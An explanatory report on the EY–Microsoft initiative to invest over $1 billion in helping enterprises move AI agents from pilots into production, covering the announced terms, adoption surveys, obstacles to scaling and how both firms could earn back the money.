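# The EY–Microsoft $1 billion initiative for enterprise AI adoption

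## What EY and Microsoft announced in May 2026

The EY–Microsoft initiative is a joint programme to help large organisations move artificial intelligence from small trials into everyday work. Microsoft and EY, a global network of accounting and consulting firms, announced it on 21 May 2026 and said they would together invest more than US$1 billion over five years. Microsoft's engineers and EY's consultants are to work in joint teams at clients, starting in finance, tax, risk, human resources and supply chain. Errol Gardner, EY's global head of consulting, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Microsoft and EY to Spend $1 Billion to Help Clients Adopt AI* (2026) that clients can "really receive a return on investment" once a project grows beyond a trial.

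Almost everything outsiders know about the arrangement comes from a press release from EY (2026) and Microsoft's blog post *From AI pilots to enterprise impact*. Both are partly marketing, and neither gives much detail.

### Pilots, production, agents and Copilot

A staff travel claim can explain the vocabulary. An employee returns from a trip with a hotel bill and taxi receipts and fills in a claim form. Someone in finance checks the claim against the company's travel rules, asks about anything missing, and pays it.

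Microsoft 365 Copilot (Copilot) is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The employee can ask it to find the hotel confirmation in old e-mails, add up the taxi fares in a spreadsheet and draft a note explaining why the room cost more than the limit. The employee still fills in the form and sends it.

An AI agent does more of the job, using a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to carry out a task in several steps with tools and company data. Given the same claim, an agent might read the receipts, look up the city's spending limit, compare the amounts with the company card statement, write to the employee about a missing receipt and prepare the payment for a manager to approve. Both companies heavily use the phrase "agentic AI", which means AI of this sort.

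Suppose a company builds such an agent. In a pilot, thirty people in one office send it their claims for two months. A clerk copies the claims across by hand and checks every answer. The agent has no connection to the payment system, so a mistake wastes only a few minutes of the clerk's time. In production, the agent handles the whole company's claims every month. It has live access to payroll and the accounts, a help desk deals with complaints, the system keeps a record that auditors can inspect, and a named manager is responsible for wrong payments. The software may be the same in both cases, but nearly everything around it has changed, and a large part of EY and Microsoft's offer is help with those changes.

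Microsoft calls a company a "Frontier Firm" when AI is "embedded across the enterprise, not layered on top". The label has no test, so a client cannot easily tell whether it qualifies.

### The announced terms

EY puts the commitment at "US$1b+ over five years" and describes it as a joint investment. Microsoft gives the same sum in its post but doesn't mention the five-year timeframe.

The offer centres on joint teams. Microsoft supplies forward deployed engineers (FDEs), who work inside a client's organisation to build and install systems. EY supplies people who know the client's industry and handle change management, which means getting staff to work in a new way. The teams will use Hypervelocity Engineering, Microsoft's method for small engineering teams that use AI throughout software development. They will develop products together as well as install them, and Microsoft says they will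 stay with a client from its first use of AI to full adoption.

EY says the work will "initially" cover five business functions (finance, tax, risk, HR and supply chain) and five industry groups (financial services; industrials and energy; consumer and retail; government; and health care). This wording leaves room for other functions and industries to be added later.

EY promises "shared governance, aligned commercial models, and accountability across both organizations". Shared governance presumably means that managers from both sides will oversee the work together. EY does not explain "aligned commercial models", which could mean anything from a single joint invoice to two separate contracts with coordinated prices.

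The announcement also covers EY's own use of the technology. EY calls itself "Client Zero", the first user of what it will sell (Microsoft's version is "Customer Zero"). It first gave Copilot to 150,000 people and reports that this raised productivity by 15%. It is now extending Copilot to its whole workforce through Microsoft 365 E7, a licence bundle that Microsoft also sells as Frontier Suite.

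Some secondary reports misstate details of the announcement. Some say the initiative will run for three years, but the period is five years. Some also attach a number of countries to it. The only such number in EY's release is in the standard company description at the end, where EY says its teams can serve clients in more than 150 countries and territories. That figure describes EY's general reach, not where the joint teams will work. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the number of EY professionals as about 500,000 and describes the deal as a funding round with Microsoft as lead investor. EY puts its workforce at more than 400,000, and the announcement doesn't mention Microsoft buying a stake in EY.

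BriefGlance's *EY and Microsoft Commit $1B+ to Scale Enterprise AI Beyond Pilots* makes a more misleading error. It says EY was already running Copilot for 400,000 employees and had gained 15% in productivity as a result. The 15% gain applies to the first 150,000 users, and the 400,000 figure was a plan. *EY revenue hits USD $57 billion as AI demand surges* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 203,000 employees held Copilot licences at the end of EY's financial year in June, and 381,000 held them by October, so the roll-out had reached roughly half of the staff when EY and Microsoft made their announcement.

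### Who the partners are

EY is a network of legally separate firms that share a name. Its central entity, Ernst & Young Global Limited, is a UK company limited by guarantee (a legal form without shareholders). Neither it nor EYGM Limited, which issued the press release, serves clients; the member firms do. A manufacturer in Ohio that wanted a joint team would therefore presumably sign with Ernst & Young LLP, the US member firm.

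Member firms can also start their own initiatives. In November 2026, EY announced that its US firm was creating a role for forward deployed engineers in its audit practice that combines audit knowledge with AI and engineering skills (EY, 2026).

EY's network had 406,209 people in the financial year to June 2025, according to Scottish Financial News' *Tax and AI consulting drive 4% revenue growth at EY*. Its revenue the following year was $57 billion. Bacudo breaks this down by EY's four arms, all of which are part of the initiative.

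| Arm | What it sells | Revenue, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Audits of company accounts and related checks | $18.9bn |
| Consulting | Advice and project work on technology, operations and staff | $17.4bn |
| Tax | Tax returns and tax advice | $13.8bn |
| EY-Parthenon | Strategy advice and work on mergers and acquisitions | $6.8bn |

EY-Parthenon is the most recent of these to take its present form. EY merged its Parthenon strategy business with the rest of its transactions business during the 2025 financial year, according to The Irish Times' *EY revenue rises as AI consulting offsets slowdown in deal work* (2025). Assurance is the largest arm, but an EY firm may sell only certain other services to a company it audits.

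Among its contributions, besides the engineers and Copilot, Microsoft names Azure, its cloud service, which rents out computing power and storage; Foundry, a set of tools for building and running AI applications and agents; Fabric, which gathers a company's data in one place for analysis; and its security products. In the travel-claim example, engineers would build the agent in Foundry, Fabric would hold the claims and card records, and Azure would run the whole system. EY's people would decide which claims the agent may handle alone and train the finance staff to work with it.

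### The alliance before 2026

The two companies had been selling together for years. On 11 August 2021 Microsoft (2021) announced an expansion of the relationship that the partners said offered an "incremental US$15b growth opportunity" over the next five years. Its themes, much like those of 2026, were modernising back offices, moving regulated industries to the cloud, and building a "data fabric", a common layer connecting the data that a large company keeps in separate systems. MSPoweruser reported that Microsoft also committed to working with EY to train more than 150,000 EY professionals in Microsoft technologies, and that EY would extend its EY Microsoft Services Group.

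That five-year window ran to August 2026, so the new initiative was announced three months before the old one was due to finish. In the May 2026 documents, neither company reports how much of the US$15 billion materialised. The 2021 figure was for hoped-for growth, so it is not comparable with the 2026 spending commitment.

AI became central to EY's plans in the years before the initiative. According to its alliance page, EY launched EY.ai, its umbrella platform for AI, on 13 September 2023, following an investment of US$1.4 billion. On 5 March 2025 EY announced that it would move to a cloud version of S/4HANA, SAP's business software, running on Azure. EY's first Copilot roll-out, which Microsoft has described in a customer story, also came before the initiative. On 7 April 2026, six weeks before the joint announcement, EY said it was introducing AI agents across its audit work worldwide.

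By then, EY was buying Microsoft's software, selling projects built on it, and working for Microsoft itself. One case study on EY's alliance page describes how EY is helping Microsoft overhaul the way it manages compliance risk.

Neither company works exclusively with the other. EY says it has 119 active alliances with other companies. On 2 July 2026, six weeks after the announcement, Microsoft launched the Microsoft Frontier Company, its own $2.5 billion business for putting AI into customers' operations. *Microsoft Puts $2.5B Into New ‘Frontier’ Division To Accelerate Enterprise AI* (Millward, 2026) lists EY as one of five firms that Microsoft credits with established forward-deployed-engineering partnerships. The other four, Accenture, Capgemini, KPMG and PwC, compete with EY for consulting work.

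### What the companies have not disclosed

The largest gaps concern the money. EY and Microsoft have not said how they split the $1 billion, which EY entities will contribute EY's share, or how much of the total is cash. An "investment" of this kind could consist largely of staff time, training, discounted software or free computing, all valued at prices the companies choose, so the cash committed could be much less than $1 billion.

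It is also unclear whether the money is new. In October 2025, EY said it was already spending more than US$1 billion a year on developing AI platforms and products (EY, 2025). If the partners spend exactly $1 billion, spread evenly over five years, their joint spending would be $200 million a year, less than a fifth of what EY alone was already spending. Part of the initiative could therefore be existing budgets under a new name, though no published information confirms this or rules it out.

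Paul Clark, who leads EY's alliance with Microsoft, gives the fullest indication of what the money is for. In remarks in OODA Loop's *Microsoft, EY to spend $1 billion on helping customers buy agentic AI*, he says that it will support clients' pioneering AI projects and skills development, and that clients will be able to draw on it as needed. This suggests that some of the money may subsidise early projects. Clark also says that EY is training its own forward deployed engineers with Microsoft's help, which the press release does not mention.

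EY and Microsoft also did not say how many engineers their joint teams will have. Business Today's *Microsoft launches a $2 billion AI Unit, employs 6,000 forward deployment engineers* (2026) reports Microsoft's figure of 6,000 for its Frontier Company, though the headline understates that unit's budget. It is unclear whether the engineers working with EY are part of the same 6,000.

The announcement gives no target for how many clients the teams will serve and names no first customer. *Microsoft Spent $1B to Fix AI's Pilot Problem*, a commentary, reports that 20 joint projects in financial services and health care were already under way at the time. Neither company's account includes that figure, so it is best left aside until one of them confirms it.

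EY and Microsoft also have not said how they will judge success. They promised "measurable" outcomes but named no measure, such as the share of clients' pilots that reach production within a year or the amount clients save. The only firm number in the announcement is a spending figure, which the companies could meet even if no client's agent moved past the pilot stage.

Few details have emerged since the announcement. EY now calls the programme the "EY-Microsoft Value Creation Initiative" on its alliance page. It mentioned the programme again with its annual results in October 2026, but Bacudo's report on those results gives no new terms. EY said its revenue from AI services grew 49% over the year, but that year ended less than six weeks after the announcement, so hardly any of the growth can have come from the initiative.

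## Why company AI projects stop at the pilot stage

EY and Microsoft's offer is based on the assumption that companies can run AI pilots but fail to put them into wider use. The main official and academic surveys count the firms that use AI, and some report what executives think it has done for the business, but they don't track how many individual pilots reach production. The evidence for the assumption is therefore indirect, and it is better for some kinds of AI than for others.

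### How many firms use AI, and where

In early May 2026, 19.8% of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the group closest to EY's clients, 37% had.

These numbers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". By that measure, use rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The Bureau then asked about use "in any business function", and about 18% of firms said yes at the end of the year. Much of that jump presumably came from the new question. The old question is closer to asking about core processes, and only about one firm in ten said yes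 to it.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examines which business functions use AI. It draws on extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%, so the figures could be off if AI users were more likely to reply. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while sourcing, production and distribution were the least common. None of the initiative's five starting functions is in the top three, and one of them, supply chain, consists largely of sourcing and distribution. The survey doesn't show whether the partners have chosen the areas with the most room to grow or areas where firms have found less use for AI.

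Executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firm used AI. The survey listed technologies from text generation to robotics and counted any firm that picked at least one. A manufacturer whose marketing team makes pictures with AI therefore counts as a user, even if it uses no AI in its factory or accounting. Most of the answers were also weighted by employment, which gives large firms more influence.

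European figures are closer to the Census Bureau's. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The share was around 55% among large enterprises, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells AI projects, put adoption at 88% of organisations in 2025.

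A lot of AI also enters companies without a pilot. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of US workers were using generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms that reported using AI. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais) found that over half of the smaller UK firms in its early-2026 sample used AI, mostly generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, which an employee can start using in an afternoon. Any problem of stalled pilots mainly concerns systems that a company builds for a particular job and connects to its own records, like the travel-claim agent.

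### What firms have gained so far

When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years, 89% reported no impact. That figure includes firms that don't use AI. If all of those firms answered "no impact", about 16% of the firms that use AI (11 out of every 69) saw some change.

The average gain over the three years was 0.29%. This figure is rough because the executives chose from broad bands, each counted as a single value, such as 2.5% for a small gain. The period also began before most firms had the technology. In the UK, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the following winter, which means many firms there had used it for only a few months.

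The same executives expect a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. They may be right, but there's little record to judge them by. Predicting what they will earn from AI is harder for firms than predicting whether they will use it, which they seem able to do. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

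*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) calls AI adoption "widespread but shallow", based on a survey of 734 US finance executives in late 2025. According to the Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026), 80% of firms planned to invest in AI during 2026, but the median large firm (500 or more employees) expected to spend only $300,000, or $258 per employee. More than half of large firms' AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training.

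Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues estimated that AI raised productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*. Revenue per employee implied a gain of only about 0.6%. The researchers think the difference probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive and improvements in quality that sales figures miss. The executives may also have overestimated the gain.

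Research that uses company accounts gives mixed results. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviews this work, including an analysis of EU and US firms from 2019 to 2024 in which AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly at large firms. The gain came through more equipment and software per worker (capital deepening), but Baslandze and colleagues found little of this at the typical US firm. That lends some support to EY and Microsoft's argument that a company has to do more than hand out licences. The review also covers a French study of older, predictive AI, in which firms that used AI had more volatile productivity growth, especially those that bought their AI instead of developing it.

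*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares the largest US companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds no consistent link between deeper adoption and revenue per employee. Weaker companies may be more eager to adopt AI, which would hide a real benefit.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on stalled pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab group that develops ways for AI agents to work together across the internet. Fortune's *MIT report 95 percent generative AI pilots at companies failing* (Estrada, 2025) brought it to a wide audience, reporting that about 5% of pilots led to rapid revenue growth and the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) said investors had taken this as a verdict on AI as a whole, which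 wasn't quite what the research had found.

The 95% figure seems to come from misreading a chart about AI tools made for a specific task. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI, points out that the other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. About a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. Even this reading is uncertain, because Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complains that the chart doesn't make clear which group each percentage refers to.

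The standard for success was also high. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and according to Wiblin it had only six months to do so. A pilot that broke even, or was on course to pay for itself the following year, counted as a failure. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor quoted by Raynovich, notes that a project labelled "unsuccessful" in the report may therefore still have produced some return. General-purpose chatbots did much better on the same chart, with 40% of organisations using them successfully.

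The sample was also small. Estrada's article gave 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report itself, and thinks the 5% is based on the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If, for example, ten of the 52 ran a pilot and three succeeded, the true success rate for pilots could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, even if the 52 were a random sample, which nobody claims.

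Wiblin also objects that the four authors have a conflict of interest. They all work on AI agents, one as a product manager at Microsoft, and they concluded that companies need agent technology and should buy it from outside vendors, which is very close to what EY and Microsoft now sell.

The report suggests that, in a small group of organisations using the AI models of 2024, tools built for one task reached profitable use much less often than general chatbots did. It can't establish a failure rate for pilots in 2026, and neither can Raynovich's counter-evidence, a database of more than 130 published company successes that he admits leans towards projects that worked.

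### The obstacles between pilot and production

Eurostat asks firms that don't use AI why they don't. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the 2025 answers from companies with more than 250 employees.

| Reason for not using AI | Share of large EU firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.32% |
| Data protection and privacy | 9.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 8.12% |
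| Missing or poor data | 6.94% |
| Incompatible equipment, software or systems | 6.02% |
| Cost | 5.51% |
| Ethical concerns | 3.36% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 1.55% |

These firms may never have run a pilot, so the table is only a rough guide to why pilots stall, but it does suggest which obstacles managers expect. The travel-claim agent faces most of them, along with some that Eurostat doesn't ask about.

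Scattered data is often the first obstacle. During the pilot, a clerk gathers everything the AI agent needs, but in production the agent has to find the receipt in one system, the trip in another and the employee's spending limit in a third, and the three systems may identify the employee differently. Engineers from the joint EY–Microsoft team can connect these records in Microsoft Fabric. Someone at the client still has to decide which record is right when two conflict, and staff have to keep entering the data properly after the engineers leave.

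An old accounting program may not let other software enter payments. Engineers can work around this by building a connector or by having the AI agent use the program's screens as a person would. But if the program needs to be replaced, that may take the client years and cost far more than the agent.

Access rights are another problem. An agent that handles every claim needs access to card statements and payroll data, and an assistant that searches everything an employee can open may find a salary file that somebody shared too widely years ago. Microsoft's security products can restrict and record what an agent opens, and EY knows the rules in regulated industries. But only the client can decide who should see what, and it must defend that decision to its staff and regulators.

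It may also be unclear who owns the process. Finance pays the travel claims, HR writes the travel policy and IT runs the systems, so when the agent rejects a claim that a human would have approved, each department can say another is responsible. EY's consultants can map the process and recommend an owner, but neither EY nor Microsoft can give a client's manager authority over another department. The "accountability across both organizations" in the announcement refers to EY and Microsoft, not to the client's departments.

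Many companies can't measure a pilot's value because they didn't record, for example, how long claims took to process or how often clerks made mistakes before introducing the agent. Impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements, since Baslandze and colleagues found a gap between perceived and measured gains. EY can design the measurements, but a client would be wise to collect the data itself because EY and Microsoft have an interest in a good result. Ideally, the client would compare staff who have the tool with similar staff who don't, as researchers have done with Copilot.

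Staff habits are harder to change than software. Wiblin notes that in NANDA's own survey, the main reason pilots stalled was unwillingness to adopt new tools. Even the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% didn't use it at work at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that some firms have adopted AI but their workers don't use it in their tasks.

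EY's training and change management bear directly on this problem and may be the most useful things it brings, but they can't determine what happens to people's jobs. Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while US employees expected it to add 0.5%. A clerk who suspects the executives are right has little reason to help the agent improve, and only the employer can offer any assurance about jobs.

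A system's running costs are easy to ignore while only thirty people use it, but they grow with use. They include computing, support, monitoring and human checking. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that McKinsey's 2026 survey found operating costs were limiting AI use at several companies. Even if the initiative subsidises a client's first project, the client will have to pay the full cost once the subsidy ends, and the agent may no longer be worth it.

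The last obstacle is error, because an error rate that is manageable in a pilot can create a large workload at full scale. Suppose the agent handles each claim in five steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right. It then gets about 95% of claims entirely right. If 30 people each file one claim a month, a two-month pilot produces 60 claims, and the clerk has to fix about three. At 10,000 claims a month, about 490 go wrong. Checking every claim for two minutes would take over 330 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time clerks.

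The joint team can reduce this burden by testing the agent on old claims, adding automatic checks and sending only doubtful cases to a person. Better models also reduce it, and a company gets those without the initiative. The client has to decide how many wrong payments are acceptable and who is responsible for them.

### Pilots that were not worth extending

Some pilots stop because the idea was poor. Companies run pilots to find this out cheaply, so a company that ends half its pilots may be managing them well.

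The Eurostat figures are only weak evidence against this explanation. Only 1.55% of large firms said AI wasn't useful to them, but Markeviciute reads too much into this number in concluding that most companies see AI's potential value. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (2026) describes the answers as coming from firms that had considered using AI, and a firm that saw no use for it would probably not have considered it. The answers are also about AI in general, and a manager who believes AI is useful can still find that the travel-claim agent isn't.

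Other surveys give more reason to doubt the technology itself. Finance executives at US firms that hadn't invested in AI in 2025 cited immature technology and uncertain capabilities among their main reasons, along with untrained staff and privacy. In Census Bureau data reported by JBizNews, nearly 82% of firms with fewer than five employees called AI "not applicable" to their business. Firms that small are not EY's market, but their answer suggests that not using AI can be a sensible choice.

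Firms that use AI in only a few functions may likewise be stuck, or they may have found the few places where it pays. Bonney and colleagues found that firms which use AI more widely also tend to perform better commercially. This fits EY and Microsoft's argument, but it could equally be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

Researchers would need to know why each pilot ended to separate stalled pilots from bad ones, and the large surveys don't collect that information. EY and Microsoft could record it for their own clients, though they presumably earn more when a project goes ahead than when it stops. A client can protect itself by deciding, before the joint team arrives, what would make it stop the project. For the travel-claim agent, the client might stop if handling each claim, including checking, costs at least as much as it did with a clerk.

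## Who pays, for what, and how the money comes back

A client that puts an AI agent into production will probably keep paying EY for consulting and Microsoft for software long after the first project ends. That later income is the most plausible reason for the partners to spend $1 billion on getting clients started. Neither has published a budget for the initiative or a forecast of what it will earn, but list prices, recent financial results and a few assumptions are enough to estimate roughly how they could recover the money.

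### What the $1 billion could consist of

Much of the $1 billion could be staff time. Suppose a Microsoft engineer and an EY consultant spend a week on a client's travel-claim agent, and the client pays only for the consultant. If the engineer costs Microsoft $1,500 a day and Microsoft would normally charge $3,000, the engineer's five days are an investment of $7,500 at cost or $15,000 at the usual rate. EY and Microsoft have not said how they value such work.

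Microsoft could also give a client cloud credits, an allowance of free computing on Azure. A $100,000 credit costs Microsoft less than $100,000, because the list price includes a profit. When the credit runs out, the client is already using the agent and starts paying for the computing.

Spending on training could also count toward the $1 billion. EY spent $448 million on training and development in the year to June 2026, according to *EY global revenue hits $57bn* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). AI courses made up 5.2 million of the 26.6 million hours its staff spent on formal learning, according to Bacudo. If an hour of AI training costs the same as any other, EY already spends about $88 million a year on it, which would come to $438 million over five years. The partners could therefore get more than two-fifths of the way to $1 billion by counting courses that EY would have run anyway. There is no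 public evidence that they are doing this, but the announcement does not rule it out.

The rest could fund software development and marketing, such as demonstrations and sales material. Microsoft already offers its partners ready-made resources for selling E7.

Paul Clark, EY's alliance leader, gave two uses for the money, and both fit this list. Support for clients' pioneering projects suggests free or cheap staff time, and perhaps credits. "Capability building", as OODA Loop calls it, suggests training, possibly for EY's people as well as the client's. The partners have published no rules on who qualifies for support, so they can presumably decide case by case, and a large or well-known client may get better terms than a smaller one. Clients in talks with EY have reason to ask what support is available before agreeing a price.

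### How large the sum is

Even if EY paid the whole bill in equal installments, $200 million a year would be about 0.35% of its latest annual revenue of $57 billion.

The sum is even smaller relative to Microsoft's finances. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show revenue of $92.3 billion and net income of $36.6 billion for the three months to September 2026. That is about $1 billion of revenue a day, equal to the initiative's entire five-year budget. Microsoft's capital spending in the same quarter was $45.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). At that rate, Microsoft spends the initiative's average annual budget of $200 million in less than ten hours.

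The money could still matter to the clients who get some of it. If each engineer or consultant costs $400,000 a year including travel and overheads, $200 million would pay for 500 people, or 100 teams of five, for a year. But either partner could lose its whole contribution without much harm, so the size of the commitment is weak evidence of their confidence in the initiative.

### What Microsoft can earn

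Microsoft charges companies for AI in two ways, by a fixed monthly fee for each user's licence (a "seat") and by the amount of AI they use.

Copilot's list price is $30 per user per month. By March 2026, just over 3% of Microsoft's 450 million business subscribers had bought it, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company. That is roughly 14 million seats. Microsoft had been offering some customers discounts, apparently without much effect. Customers who don't buy Copilot at a lower price may need help finding a use for it, which may be why Microsoft is now willing to spend money on engineers.

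Sales have been growing quickly from that base. Microsoft said in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, published the same month, that paid Copilot seats had risen by more than 160% in a year. It also said that 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, used Copilot, though a company with a few dozen users could presumably count towards that. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that, by October, the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had risen more than eightfold in a year. The 3% figure is therefore out of date, but it has no public replacement because Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot users.

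E7, the bundle EY is adopting, brings in more money per user. It combines Copilot, Microsoft 365 E5 (which includes the Office programs and advanced security), and Agent 365 (a tool for monitoring and controlling a company's AI agents).

| Licence | List price per user per month, from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E3 (Office programs, fewer security features) | $39 |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | $60 |
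| Copilot | $30 |
| Agent 365 | $15 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 (E5, Copilot, Agent 365 and further security tools) | $99 |

E5, Copilot and Agent 365 would cost $105 separately, so E7 is a small saving for a customer that wants all three. For a customer that has only E5, moving to E7 raises the price by 65%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that E7 had "millions" of paid seats. If that means at least two million, and all 381,000 of EY's Copilot users have E7, EY could account for up to 19% of them.

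A Copilot licence costs the company $30 a month per employee, however much the employee uses it, while a travel-claim agent on consumption pricing adds to the bill with every claim it handles. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that charging for consumption on top of seats raises the average revenue per user. The number of Copilot customers paying for usage grew by more than 75% in the quarter, though Millward's report gives no starting number. On 1 December Microsoft was due to switch on usage billing by default for its small-business Copilot licences, with an adjustable spending limit. EY's clients are mostly much larger, but the change shows that Microsoft is moving towards charging for usage.

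Consumption spending is tied to how much a client uses the agents, although Nadella described it as "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". An agent that misreads a receipt and tries again three times uses more computing than one that reads it correctly, so the client pays more for the same result. Nadella also said that Microsoft doesn't want customers to buy more than they need. There's some reason to believe this, because a customer that feels overcharged can cut back. But a Microsoft engineer who makes an agent cheaper to run also reduces Microsoft's income from it.

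Hood expects business users to adopt consumption pricing more slowly than programmers have. She named the Frontier Company, Microsoft's engineering unit, as one way to teach customers when paying by consumption is worthwhile. So Microsoft expects its engineering work to support sales, at least in that unit. The engineers who work with EY may well have the same role.

### What EY can earn

EY earns fees for planning a project, preparing the client's data, training its staff and supporting the system afterwards. EY (2025) reported a 30% rise in AI-related revenue for the year to June 2025, and the increase the following year was 49%. If EY measured both in the same way, its AI revenue nearly doubled in two years, but the announcements give only growth rates, and high rates are easier to reach from a small base.

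EY also says that revenue linked to its alliance partners has grown by 34% a year over the past decade, according to Bacudo. That would make it about 19 times as large as it was ten years ago. The figure covers all of EY's alliances, and "linked" could include projects that would have gone ahead without the partner. Still, this growth suggests why EY would invest in an alliance before knowing exactly what it will get back.

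The initiative could also give EY products to sell. Consulting firms usually have to add staff to grow, because someone has to work every hour they bill, whereas software can be built once and adapted for other clients. Suppose the partners spend $2 million building a travel-claim agent for one client and $300,000 adapting it for each client after that. At a price of $1 million, they lose $1 million on the first sale and make $700,000 on each later one, so they are in profit by the third client.

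Wayne Roye, who runs a New York company that sells Microsoft technology, told Millward that solutions that work the same way every time are more valuable than customised agents. EY is moving in this direction. EY (2026) introduced a portfolio called Integrated Solutions in August, and Microsoft describes its work with EY as a "repeatable blueprint" for use across industries and countries.

The partners have not said who will own the software they develop with clients. A client that provides its records, staff time and knowledge of how claims go wrong may be helping to build a product its competitors will buy. It could reasonably ask for a lower price, a share of later sales or a period of exclusive use.

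### Free work as a way to win customers

Lane Shelton, director of advisory services at Directions on Microsoft, gives the clearest explanation of why Microsoft might give engineering work away. "Free deployment is the customer acquisition cost and the consumption meters are the payback," Shelton says in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’* (Foley, 2026). Shelton says Microsoft did the same, very successfully, when it helped companies move their systems to Azure. Shelton's firm advises Microsoft's customers, so it has an interest in warning them about future bills, but Hood's remarks to investors are consistent with Shelton's explanation.

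Shelton was talking about the Frontier Company, but the argument also applies to Microsoft's side of the EY initiative, because Microsoft earns the same consumption revenue from an agent on Azure whoever builds it. EY's consultants may even win customers more cheaply than Microsoft's own engineers, if clients pay the consultants' fees.

The argument fits EY less well. EY doesn't own Azure, and it has to pay its consultants out of fees. If it waived $1 million in fees and earned a 20% profit margin on later work, it would need $5 million of that work to recover the money. Unless Microsoft covers some of its costs, EY is therefore more likely to charge from the start, or to give free work only to clients that seem certain to buy more.

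The partners' interests can also diverge during a project. Microsoft benefits most when the client gets many agents running quickly, but EY, if it charges by the day, earns more when the client needs a lot of help getting there. Neither company has said that joint work will be free, and Clark's remarks suggest only that some early projects will get support.

### What EY's own licences would cost

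EY is a large customer of Microsoft as well as its partner. Microsoft lists E7 at $99 per user per month. For 400,000 people, the yearly cost at list price would be:

$99 × 12 × 400,000 = $475.2 million

This is only an illustration, because EY's discount is unknown. It may be large, since EY is a big buyer and gives Microsoft useful publicity, but it would have to exceed 58% before EY's yearly payments fell below the $200 million that the two companies together plan to invest each year.

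Not all of this would be new income for Microsoft, since EY was already using its software. If EY previously had E5 for everyone and Copilot for 150,000 people, that would cost $342 million a year at the same list prices, and the move to E7 would add about $133 million. If Microsoft is contributing half of the $200 million, EY's upgrade alone could bring in more than Microsoft contributes, although some of the extra revenue would go toward running the software.

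A discount could also be part of the investment. If Microsoft gave EY 20% off and counted that towards the initiative, it could claim to have contributed $95 million a year, or $475 million over five years, without paying anyone. The partners have given no sign that they count discounts, but they haven't ruled it out. A breakdown of the $1 billion into cash, staff time and discounts would show whether they do.

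### What a subsidised project could return

Suppose a client has 20,000 staff, all of whom already have E5, and a joint team of ten works there for nine months without charge. At $400,000 per person per year, the team's work costs $3 million, and Microsoft pays all of it.

After the project, half of the staff move to E7 at list price, which adds $39 per person per month. The client also runs ten agents, each handling 10,000 tasks a month at 50 cents per task, which adds another $50,000 a month. After paying to run the software, Microsoft keeps 60% of the extra revenue. All these figures are assumptions, and only the share of staff who upgrade varies in the table.

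| Staff who move to E7 | Extra revenue per month | Amount Microsoft keeps | Months to recover $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $128,000 | $76,800 | 39 |
| 50% | $440,000 | $264,000 | 11 |
| 100% | $830,000 | $498,000 | 6 |

Microsoft gets its money back within a year if half of the staff upgrade, but takes more than three years if only a tenth do. It therefore has a strong reason to press for company-wide licences, even if the project's main benefit comes from a few agents in the finance department.

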